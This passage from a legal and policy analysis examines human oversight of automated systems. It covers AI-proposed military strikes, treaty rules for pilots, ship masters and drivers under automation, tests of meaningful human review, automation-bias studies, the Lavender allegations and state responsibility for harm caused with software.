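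The mistakes may also be concentrated in one kind of target, which the overall figure of 5% would not show. Suppose 40 of the 200 targets are vehicles that the system spotted at night, and eight of the ten mistakes are among them. One in five of those proposals is then wrong, compared with one in 80 of the others. A commander who knows this should send the drone to check these vehicles first, and hold back strikes on any she cannot check.

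She should not treat the ten mistakes as acceptable collateral damage. Proportionality concerns the incidental harm from attacking a military objective. If a house contains only a family, destroying it brings no military advantage to weigh against their deaths. The known error rate therefore matters mainly for verifying targets.

For the other 190 targets she still has to consider proportionality, and the system may help her very little with this. A 95% confidence score that a building is a weapons store contains no information about who lives next door. Some states assess the advantage of an attack as a whole rather than strike by strike, but she still needs an estimate of the civilians at each site. If software supplies that estimate too, she needs to know what it is based on, because a count based on mobile phones, for example, would miss young children.

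The facts may also change while a proposal waits for approval. Even if the system correctly flagged the ICRC's bus at nine o'clock, a strike that the commander approves at noon may be unlawful. Each proposal should therefore show the time of its latest information, and the commander needs a way to stop a strike after approving it.

An approval in the system's log will not be enough to show that she did any of this. A Lieber Institute article on decision-support systems points out that human approval shows someone authorised the action but does not by itself establish that the commander understood the recommendation. The army should also record what she saw, which further checks she ordered, and how much civilian harm she expected when she approved the strike.

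## Treaties that name who has the final say: aircraft, ships and road vehicles

The expert group on autonomous weapons spent three years debating how much human judgement and control to require. Transport regulators had a clearer starting point because their rules already put a pilot, a ship's master or a driver in command. As automation improved, regulators could keep that person on board, move them elsewhere or do without them, and they have chosen differently for each kind of vehicle. Their rules show how states respond when a treaty gives a decision to a person and a machine becomes able to make it, though they do not govern the strike case because they exclude military aircraft and warships.

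### Aircraft

The Chicago Convention of 1944 is the main treaty on international civil aviation. Its Annex 2 gives the pilot-in-command "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft while in command", so she can refuse to take off or divert to another airport even if the airline objects. She is also responsible for following the rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not", and she remains in command even if an autopilot flies most of the journey.

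A pilot who has final authority may still be required to follow software. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had received conflicting instructions, to climb from their automatic collision-avoidance system and to descend from an air traffic controller, and they followed the controller. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that writes the annexes, later made clear that pilots must follow the system in such a conflict unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots can still refuse on that ground, but they have only seconds to decide.

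The Chicago Convention also provides for aircraft without pilots. Article 8 forbids flying one over a state's territory without that state's special authorisation. ICAO reads "without a pilot" to mean without a pilot on board, so the article covers a drone flown from the ground as well as one that flies itself. The article lets each state decide whether to allow such flights and does not reserve flying to people.

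ICAO's technical rules are stricter. Annex 2 has covered remotely piloted aircraft since 2012, on the assumption that a licensed remote pilot is flying them. ICAO left out fully autonomous aircraft, which don't allow a pilot to intervene in the flight. More detailed standards for international operators were due to apply from 26 November 2026, and they also depend on a remote pilot. An airline could therefore use a pilot on the ground, but it could not run an international flight under these standards without a pilot.

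ICAO's council can change this without a new treaty. It can amend an annex by a two-thirds vote, and the amendment takes effect unless a majority of member states disapproves.

### Ships

Regulation V/34-1 of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), as quoted by shipinspection.eu, forbids the owner, the charterer or anyone else to "prevent or restrict" a decision that the ship's master considers necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment. SOLAS also makes a safety management code compulsory. That code, the *International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (2018) from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, requires the company to establish that the master has "the overriding authority and the responsibility to make decisions" on safety and pollution. The owner still chooses the cargo and the port, but cannot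 order the master to sail through a hurricane to arrive on time.

Regulation V/34-1 could apply to software, even though its drafters had in mind shipowners who put pressure on masters. An owner who installs a navigation system that the master cannot override has arguably restricted the master's decisions as effectively as one who threatens to dismiss her. The owner would be in breach, so the regulation could apply without treating software as a person.

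SOLAS has long allowed automatic steering on condition that a person can take over. In heavy traffic, poor visibility or other hazardous conditions, regulation V/24 requires that the crew be able to take manual control immediately and that the officer on watch have a qualified helmsperson available without delay (consolidated text in Overheid.nl, *Internationaal Verdrag voor de beveiliging van mensenlevens op zee, 1974*, 1974).

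### The code for autonomous ships

IMO adopted a code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July and will remain voluntary for at least two years, but IMO intends to make it mandatory under SOLAS (IMO, 2026). IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* gives 2030 as the target for adopting the mandatory version and 2032 for its entry into force. Several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036.

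IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) provides that every such ship, however it operates, should have a human master with the means to intervene when necessary. The master is responsible for safe operation at all times but may work from a control centre on land. If anyone is on board, the master should be too. Several people may take turns as master during a voyage, as long as only one is responsible at any moment and each has time to understand the situation before taking over.

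The navigation system should not be able to use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval, but it may steer around a fishing boat without her approval. She keeps final authority over that manoeuvre through an override, which should be simple, independent of the system it controls and immediate in effect. The committee decided that it did not yet need separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks, so the code gives little guidance on which of her other duties she can hand over.

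*A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026), which was based on a late draft, overstates the contradiction between requiring human oversight and defining autonomous functions as ones that need no human intervention. Under the adopted definition, software determines its actions without human intervention "under specified conditions", and a master can be responsible for a system without intervening in it. Under the code, however, crew and remote operators are expected always to be ready to take over, which will limit how much labour an owner can save.

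A master ashore also depends on equipment that other people design and maintain. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, da Luz warns of a "capability gap", in which someone is responsible for the ship but lacks the information, time or means to exercise that responsibility. For example, a ship travelling at 18 knots covers about 1.7 kilometres in the three minutes that a remote master might need to understand an alarm. The code allows one centre to handle several ships, and its manning chapter sets no limit on how many one master may command.

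Some of the master's duties are hard to perform from an office. SOLAS requires her to go to the aid of people in distress at sea. If her ship has no crew, it must be designed so that survivors can climb aboard and use the rescue equipment on their own. Da Luz notes that the code calls for such plans and equipment.

IMO can move the master ashore more easily than it could abolish the post. It can amend most of the technical rules in SOLAS by tacit acceptance, which means that an amendment takes effect unless more than a third of the member governments, or governments with at least half the world's merchant tonnage, object in time. The amendment does not bind governments that object. But Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also requires each ship to be in the charge of a qualified master. States that belong to that convention would still have this duty after a SOLAS amendment,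 and the convention is much harder to amend.

### Road vehicles

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. States first loosened this rule in 2016 for driver-assistance systems that met UN technical standards or that the driver could override or switch off. They went much further with Article 34 bis, which entered into force on 14 July 2022, according to Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2021).

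Article 34 bis treats the driver requirement as satisfied while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with two sets of rules. As the UK government's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021) sets out, these are:

- domestic technical regulations and any applicable international legal instrument on vehicles and their equipment
- domestic legislation governing operation.

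The effect stops at the border. A driverless lorry that is lawful in one country cannot rely on that country's rules in the next.

The amendment defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that exercises "dynamic control" on a sustained basis. According to the Tractatenblad (2021), the Dutch treaty series, dynamic control means the real-time operational and tactical functions needed to move the vehicle, such as steering, watching the road and planning manoeuvres. A passenger can still choose the destination while the system controls the braking.

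Article 34 bis does not make the software a driver or give it a driver's duties. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* (2021) explains that countries can set their own requirements to ensure that someone or something still fulfils those duties. The article itself requires legislation on operation but does not specify what that legislation must contain, so a country could satisfy the article with a law that leaves victims unsure whom to sue.

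The British government regarded the amendment as a clarification, and argued that both the 1968 convention and its 1949 predecessor were already flexible enough for automated vehicles. The wording of Article 34 bis counts slightly against this, since states do not normally need to deem a requirement satisfied if it already is. But they do sometimes amend a treaty just to end an argument. The British reading matters more for countries such as the United States, which belongs only to the 1949 convention, because that treaty also requires a driver and nobody has amended it to cover automated driving.

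#### The 2026 regulations on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 a UN vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. The rules set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating the vehicles (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The UN Regulation, apparently number 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A parallel technical regulation requires virtual, track and road tests, and monitoring after the vehicles go on sale (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

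Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must use a safety case, a documented argument backed by evidence, to show that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. People therefore make the main judgement long before the journey, when an engineer signs the safety case and an official accepts it.

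Approval under the new regulation would help a vehicle meet the technical requirement of Article 34 bis, but the country where it drives would still need its own legislation on operation. UN vehicle regulations usually take effect several months after adoption, so a lawyer should check that this one is in force before relying on it.

### Whether the duty to answer moved with the authority

| | Aircraft | Ships | Road vehicles |
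|---|---|---|---|
| Person named in the rules | Pilot-in-command | Master | Driver |
| Where that person may be | On board or at a remote station | On board, or ashore if nobody is aboard | The vehicle may have no driver while a compliant system is driving |
| How states made room for automation | Article 8 of the 1944 treaty and later changes to its annexes | A voluntary code, with a mandatory one planned | A treaty amendment |
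| Who usually compensates people harmed | The airline, for its passengers | The shipowner, often only if someone was at fault | Whoever national law chooses, such as the vehicle's keeper or insurer |

The road amendment shows that states can take final authority over a moving vehicle away from a person altogether. The driver rule they changed exists mainly for safety, so a system that drives well enough serves its purpose. That makes the amendment a poor precedent for replacing judges, because some of the arguments for a human judge would hold even if software made fewer mistakes. But the amendment gives some support to people who read older treaties as requiring a human, because states wrote a new article before they treated a system as satisfying the driver rule. A court or army that relies on software will have to explain why it needs no similar treaty change. It could cite Britain's view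 that the road treaties were flexible even before the amendment.

The duty to compensate did not follow final authority in any of the three fields, partly because someone else often already had that duty. Under the 1999 Montreal Convention, an airline is liable for a passenger's death or injury in an accident on an international flight. Up to a set limit, it must pay even if it took every care, whether the pilot or the autopilot was flying.

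Shipping has a more worrying gap. Owners of oil tankers generally pay for spills regardless of fault, but under a widely ratified 1910 treaty on collisions, compensation depends on fault, and each side bears its own loss if the collision was accidental. An autonomous ship could sink a fishing boat because its software misread the boat's lights, even though nobody at the company or the control centre was careless. The fisherman might then recover nothing under that treaty unless a court found fault in the decision to use the software.

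da Luz points out that the new code does not settle liability. During the negotiations one state wanted the preamble to stress it, including possible strict liability for highly autonomous ships, but the adopted preamble does not mention it. Friedman raises a further doubt, that pollution by an autonomous ship might not legally be pollution because the law of the sea defines it as something people do. This is less of a problem, since the definition covers pollution that people cause "directly or indirectly", and somebody sent the ship to sea.

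For road vehicles, national legislatures have had to reassign the driver's duties themselves. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a human "technical supervisor" who can switch the vehicle off remotely, and the vehicle's keeper remains liable for accidents regardless of fault. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is bringing into force in stages, protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself. Under an earlier British law, the insurer pays the victim of a crash that the car causes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from others, such as the manufacturer if the system was defective. Each country wrote these rules separately, and Article 34 bis would affect the driver requirement in the same way if they assigned the duties to someone else.

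SOLAS is more explicit about a state's own duties. A government may entrust ship inspections to private surveyors, but under regulation I/6 it must "fully guarantee the completeness and efficiency of the inspection and survey". The autonomous ships code likewise allows recognised organisations to issue safety certificates. If a recognised organisation certifies a navigation system without testing the override, the flag state cannot answer a complaint about the inspection by blaming that organisation.

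## Testing whether the human's final say is real

The autonomous ships code requires an immediate override for the master, but she can use it well only if she notices that something is wrong. The same problem arises wherever the law allows software only if a person has the last word. Under data protection law, it matters whether a decision was "solely" automated, and the expert group on autonomous weapons referred to control and human judgment. A court applying either phrase has to decide whether the person could realistically have rejected the software's output.

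Legislators have given courts little guidance on how to test whether a human's final say is real. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills and official documents on human oversight. Seven called for "meaningful" oversight, but none defined it precisely. Those seven suggested that the reviewer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all other relevant information.

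### A working test

An investigator can turn those ideas into a practical test by adding the conditions in which the reviewer works:

| What the reviewer needs | Signs that it is missing |
|---|---|
| Time | She approves files faster than anyone could read them |
| Information | She sees a score and a summary but cannot open the documents behind them |
| Competence | She cannot explain what the score measures or name a kind of case the model gets wrong |
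| Power to refuse | Her refusal needs a manager's approval, or the payment has already stopped |
| Freedom from penalty | Refusing takes a written report while approving takes one click, or managers count refusals against her |

The investigator should then check whether the records show any refusals, especially in cases that the agency later had to correct.

No treaty contains this list, and one missing item can make a review useless. A reviewer with an hour per file still cannot discover that the model counted an income twice if she has no access to the bank records. But five seconds may be enough to compare two dates of birth.

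A near miss in Britain shows why a reviewer needs more than the AI's output. In *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of AI in the public sector, one participant described a social worker who used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to summarise an assessment. The summary reported something completely different, but she noticed before it could affect the person's care plan. A manager who had only the summary would have had nothing to check it against.

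Penalties for disagreeing with the software are harder to find, because few organisations put them in a written policy. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a Dutch city's tool for assessing welfare claims. The city stressed in its public register of algorithms that caseworkers have the final say. A legal adviser in the study noted that readers could not tell from the register what conditions caseworkers decide under. Caseworkers might be short of time, for example, or have to justify each departure from the tool to quality-assurance staff. This was a possibility rather than a finding, but an investigator could check it in an afternoon by asking to see the forms caseworkers fill in.

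Asking for reasons discourages careless or prejudiced refusals, but it becomes a problem when only refusals need them. An agency could require reasons for agreeing as well. However, reviewers with 500 files a day would soon paste in the same sentence every time, so the agency would also have to cut their workload.

The Dutch city's records had a more basic gap. The city did not count the tool's errors, so it could not know how many of them its caseworkers caught. De Troya and colleagues obtained its internal assessment of the tool's effect on fundamental rights and found no evidence of violations. But in response to a question about how it measured errors, the city wrote that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

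An investigator should also ask for records over a long period. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice. Logs from the first month alone would have misled an investigator.

### The arithmetic of the benefits case

Each of the welfare agency's two reviewers has 480 minutes a day to review 500 recommendations, which is about 58 seconds per file without breaks.

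Suppose an agency pays two people to review a model's recommendations, and the model makes 80 errors a day. If the reviewers reverse ten recommendations a day and are right about six of them, they remove six errors and add four, leaving 78.

Reversing ten recommendations at random would have corrected less than one error on average. The reviewers found six of the 80 errors, so they can evidently recognise some mistakes. They most likely missed the rest because of their workload.

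A low reversal rate, like a high agreement rate, proves nothing until someone compares it with the model's error rate:

| | Model's errors per 1,000 | Reversals | Correct reversals | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benefits case | 80 | 10 | 6 | 78 |
| A better model with excellent reviewers | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The same model with reviewers who refuse often but badly | 80 | 80 | 8 | 144 |

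The excellent reviewers reverse no more recommendations than the reviewers in the benefits case. The reviewers with the highest reversal rates leave claimants worse off than the model would alone. A target for reversals would therefore be a mistake, even though it would produce impressive records.

Green makes a related objection to official guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that decisions are solely automated. In Green's view, an agency that trusts an algorithm so little that it wants people to overrule it regularly should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

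The agency could find the true error rate by asking experienced officials to decide a random sample of claims without seeing the model's output. In a sample of 500, they should find about 40 errors. The sample has to include recommendations that the reviewers approved, because the missed errors are among them.

The agency could then use its reviewers' time better. Giving every file ten minutes would take 21 reviewers. If the agency can afford only two, they can give ten minutes each to 96 files a day. Suppose 60 of the 80 errors occur in the 200 claims that involve a recent change of household. If the reviewers take their 96 files from that group, those files will contain about 29 errors a day, and the reviewers would do worse than they do now only if they missed most of them.

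The agency would then have to admit that software alone decides the other 904 claims, and find a legal basis for that. If the law requires only that a person look at each file, the agency has a reason to keep the worse arrangement.

### What the experiments found

The low catch rate in the benefits case is invented, but researchers have measured the tendency behind it, which is to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. This automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

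In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal publication 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested for automation bias in 9,000 adults across nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, how thoroughly the adviser had supposedly been tested, and whether the advice was correct.

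Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these percentages measure how often people deferred, and deferring was the right choice when the AI was right and they were wrong.

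Green reviewed the wider evidence on government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly bad at overseeing them. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overruled algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention. Some studies found that judges were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The usual remedies did not work well. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it.

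The systems in that review were mostly simpler than today's, so its findings are only preliminary evidence about people who check current models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless concludes that automation bias persists with newer tools, and that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions.

One recent experiment resembles the benefits reviewers' job. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the answers themselves, imitating mistakes that language models make. Participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest, about as long as the benefits reviewers had.

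They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the mistakes that required understanding the task's rules. A welfare agency's reviewers would probably notice a misspelt name, but they might miss a student grant wrongly counted as income, which could cost the claimant far more.

Participants who had to correct every figure they rejected made fewer rejections. Their overall accuracy did not suffer, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts, which may matter when an agency chooses its reviewers.

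The evidence on whether more time helps reviewers catch errors is mixed. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time and accuracy, but slower participants caught more errors after the researchers adjusted for differences between people. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, notes that earlier findings on time pressure also conflict and that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. An agency that gives its reviewers more time should therefore test whether they catch more errors.

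Professional experience helps people resist wrong advice from software, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. A benefits official with 20 years' experience might likewise resist bad advice better than a new recruit but still follow much of it.

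Military training may help too. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all trials, including those in which the AI's advice was correct, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

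The cadets were also better at the task itself, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The civilians got 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. The adjusted figures account for this, but the researchers could not show that training caused the remaining difference. A cadet answering a survey for a little course credit is also under much less pressure than an officer in a war.

Kahn and colleagues found that both groups failed to switch to correct advice in about 45% of trials. This is only weak evidence that people distrust good advice even more than they follow bad advice, because the researchers could not separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

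More accurate software may make the reviewer's job harder. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The benefits reviewers see a wrong recommendation about once every 12 or 13 files. If the model were wrong only once in 1,000 files, each reviewer would see an error about every two days and might well stop looking for them.

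### Where human review helped

Some of the best results for human review come from a randomised trial with an American child protection agency, which had to choose which reported families to investigate (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*). For a randomly chosen share of the 4,681 referrals, social workers could consult an algorithm's score from 1 to 20, which predicted the risk that a child would end up in foster care.

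Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose social workers could see the algorithm's score. The agency did not investigate more families overall, and the workers did not simply follow the highest scores. They appear to have spent less time searching family histories and more time looking at recent changes. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the algorithm would have alone, but they could not test this directly because leaving decisions to the algorithm was legally and practically impossible.

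These social workers had several advantages over the benefits reviewers. They had information the algorithm lacked, including details of the current allegation. They decided in teams of about five, and they could ignore the tool without penalty. If the benefits reviewers see only the data the model uses, they can add little except common sense in the 58 seconds they have.

Studies of hiring differ on whether people follow an AI's bias or correct it. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose evenly between racial groups without AI, but picked the group a biased AI favoured up to 90% of the time when they had its recommendations. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), however, recruiters who reviewed an AI's recommendations made selections that were fairer to both sexes, scoring 0.791 on the researchers' measure of gender fairness, compared with at most 0.699 for the recommendations.

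Studies may disagree partly because they test different people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. When experts did work that resembled their own jobs, researchers found much weaker evidence of bias or none, although the mammogram experiment did find bias among experts.

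Doctors in one trial of a medical chatbot also seem to have kept their own judgment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that researchers could hardly tell the notes of doctors with the chatbot's help from those of doctors without it. This suggests that the doctors were not copying its assessments, but it does not show how many mistakes they would have caught.

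A lawyer should therefore avoid arguing that human review never works. An agency that relies on human review as a safeguard should have to produce evidence about its own reviewers. It could mix closed files that contain known errors into their work and count how many of the errors they catch, without putting any claimant's money at risk.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known allegation of nominal human review concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in the war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an account based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender rated people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. They said a check of several hundred names had found the system right about 90% of the time.

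One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and approving dozens a day, and felt that a human added only a stamp of approval. According to the account, the main check was whether the target was a man.

The Israeli military denied this, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful.

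Kahn and colleagues also doubt the account, writing in a footnote that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect" and citing Washington Post reporting from December 2024. In their view, the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had decided to accept. They do not explain in the footnote what was wrong with the officers' testimony.

Because the officers are anonymous, nobody outside the two publications can question them. They may have seen only one unit or the most hectic weeks of the war, and they may have wanted to shift blame to the machine or to their superiors. But soldiers who describe possible crimes have good reasons to hide their names, and several of the officers gave similar accounts, which makes their testimony somewhat more credible.

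The military has its own interest, and its description of what analysts must do does not prove that they did it. Both sides could be partly right if the military was describing its rules and the officer was describing a normal day. The logs could help settle the disagreement if they recorded how long analysts spent on each file and how many targets they rejected.

If the officers' account is accurate, the check itself was a worse problem than the shortage of time. Checking that the target is a man would catch a woman listed by mistake, but it would miss every man listed by mistake, even if the officer spent an hour on it. If the sample's 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it wrongly.

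If Kahn and colleagues are right instead, an investigator should concentrate on the commanders who set the confidence threshold for the whole target list, because even a more careful analyst could only reject individual targets without changing that threshold.

Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, argues that such systems divide responsibility among designers, data engineers, military controllers and political leaders until nobody is fully responsible for the decision. The article is openly partisan, and its accusation of genocide goes far beyond the dispute about Lavender. But its point about divided responsibility does not depend on reviews lasting only 20 seconds, because the same people would be involved if each review took ten minutes.

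In the strike case, a commander who spent 20 seconds on each of the 200 proposals would finish in about 67 minutes. The drone checks would take about 33 hours. If she approved every proposal that quickly without an urgent reason, her signature would be evidence that she had skipped a feasible check.

### The reviewer who takes the blame

Human oversight that fails to protect the public can still shield the organisation from blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this problem the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failures, which protects the system and those who built it.

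In *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, Holland Michel (2024) argues that it is unreasonable to hold someone responsible for an error they could not have detected. The paper's example is the two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners, where some people blamed humans for responding badly to technical failures that nobody had anticipated. Holland Michel warns militaries never to assume that a human in the loop ensures accountability.

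Green describes a less clear-cut case from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who called their work sloppy. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had also acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

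The investigators could have done better, as Green accepts. But at that error rate, 24 of every 25 matches were false, and the department relied on its detectives to reject nearly all of them. The chief and the companies made that choice, so they deserve more of the blame than the public statements suggested.

Something similar could happen in the benefits case. Suppose a claimant loses her flat after a wrongful suspension, and the log shows that a reviewer approved the suspension. The seller can point out that its model only made a recommendation. The agency can say that a trained official made the decision and discipline the reviewer, but the system will make another 78 mistakes the next day.

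The test of real oversight is also a fair guide to blame. A reviewer who had 58 seconds and no access to the bank records deserves very little blame, and much less than one who had 20 minutes, the whole file and the power to refuse, but approved the decision without reading the file. The commander in the strike case cannot easily claim she was powerless if she could have delayed the strikes and ordered more checks.

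Green would move the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to publish a justification, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get approval through a public process. This could delay useful tools, such as the one that made children better off when social workers used it in the American trial. But that trial also produced the kind of evidence Green wants, so the demand is not unrealistic.

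An easier reform would be to change what the log records. If it contains only the reviewer's name and the word "approved", she will be the easiest person to blame. It should also show which documents she could open, who set her quota of 500 files, and whether they knew the model was wrong 8% of the time.

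## Holding the state responsible

A state can be responsible for a wrongful suspension whether or not its agency disciplines the reviewer who approved it. For the state to be responsible, the suspension must count as its act and breach one of its international obligations. Nobody has to be at fault unless the obligation itself requires fault.

Those two elements come from Article 2 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The UN General Assembly annexed the 59 articles to a resolution, but states have never turned them into a treaty. The Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) describes the work as partly codification and partly "progressive development", so a lawyer should check that a particular article reflects custom before relying on it.

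The 2001 articles contain secondary rules, which determine when a state is responsible and what it must then do. The obligations themselves are primary rules, found in sources such as human rights treaties and humanitarian law, so nobody can win a case by citing the articles alone. Under Article 3, conduct that national law allows can still be wrongful under international law. A statute authorising the welfare agency's model therefore does not protect the state if using the model breaches a treaty.

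### Whose conduct counts as the state's

Attribution is the legal step that treats an act as the act of a particular state. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is the state's conduct, whether the organ makes laws, enforces them or judges cases. The Commission's commentary, reproduced by the African human rights institute IHRDA, extends this to provincial and local bodies. It also cites the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which has called the rule customary. A city benefits office is therefore a state organ, just as a finance ministry is. The government cannot avoid responsibility for the office's conduct by giving the office some other status in national law.

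Article 4 normally settles attribution when a public authority uses software. If a benefits office stops a payment, the state has acted, whether a clerk or a model did the calculation. The same is true if an army attacks a building that its software selected. Attribution doesn't require treating the software as an agent of the state, just as it wouldn't for a rifle or a calculator.

The other attribution rules matter when someone outside the government was involved or when an official broke the rules. Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but that national law empowers to exercise public authority. The commentary published by IHRDA gives the examples of private prison guards and airlines that carry out immigration checks. Article 5 also covers a contractor with a legal power to stop payments, but not a company that only sells the agency a model.

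Under Article 7, an organ's official conduct still counts as the state's when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. Suppose a ministry bans chatbots and a caseworker secretly uses one to refuse claims. The refusals are still acts of the state. For armed forces there is a special rule in Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, which makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". The commentary in the ICRC's *International Law Commission Report* confirms that this includes acts contrary to orders. Some commentators think it even includes what soldiers do in a private capacity, according to Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*

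Article 8 attributes to a state the conduct of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. International courts have disagreed about how much control this takes. In a 1986 case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the ICJ required effective control, meaning that the state directed or enforced the particular violations. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought overall control of an armed group, such as a role in planning its military actions, was enough.

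Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, prefers the overall control test for armed groups that use AI weapons, because opaque software makes it very hard to prove that a state directed a specific violation. That is a reasonable argument for changing the law, but the ICJ rejected the test for state responsibility in 2007, so a lawyer should prepare to prove effective control. Supplying an armed group with targeting software would not be enough under either test.

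Finally, a state can adopt private conduct as its own under Article 11. Iran did something like this after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, when its leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it. If volunteers used AI to shut down an enemy's hospital network, a government that only praised the attack would probably not have adopted it, but a government that took over the operation and kept the network offline would have.

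### Whether autonomy breaks the link

Some scholars have asked whether a weapon could become so autonomous that no human act remains to attribute to a state. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin notes that the 2001 articles deal only with human conduct and argues that attribution also needs a causal link between a person's act and the breach. An operator who cannot really influence the outcome may not provide that link, so Boutin looks for it further up the chain of command.

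| How the system works | Conduct on which Boutin bases attribution |
|---|---|
| An operator uses it as an aid and can also see the target herself | The operator's |
| It fires by itself once activated, as some air defences do | That of the people who decided to deploy it and set its limits |
| It suggests targets and an operator approves them | The operator's, or that of the people who adopted the system if her control was superficial |
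| A future system acts as an independent agent beyond human control | Possibly the system's own, as something under the state's direction or control |

Boutin dislikes the last solution because it implies that software could have moral agency or legal personality. But she concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states.

Gaeta reaches the same conclusion more directly, because she denies that attribution needs a causal link. Roberto Ago, whose reports shaped the Commission's rules on attribution, wrote that attribution had "nothing to do with a link of natural causality". On this view, when soldiers or others carrying out a function of the state launch an attack, the state has attacked whatever the weapon hits, including targets that nobody intended. Gaeta also finds Boutin inconsistent, because if the decision to deploy a weapon that fires by itself is enough for attribution in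 the second row of the table, it should be enough in the fourth.

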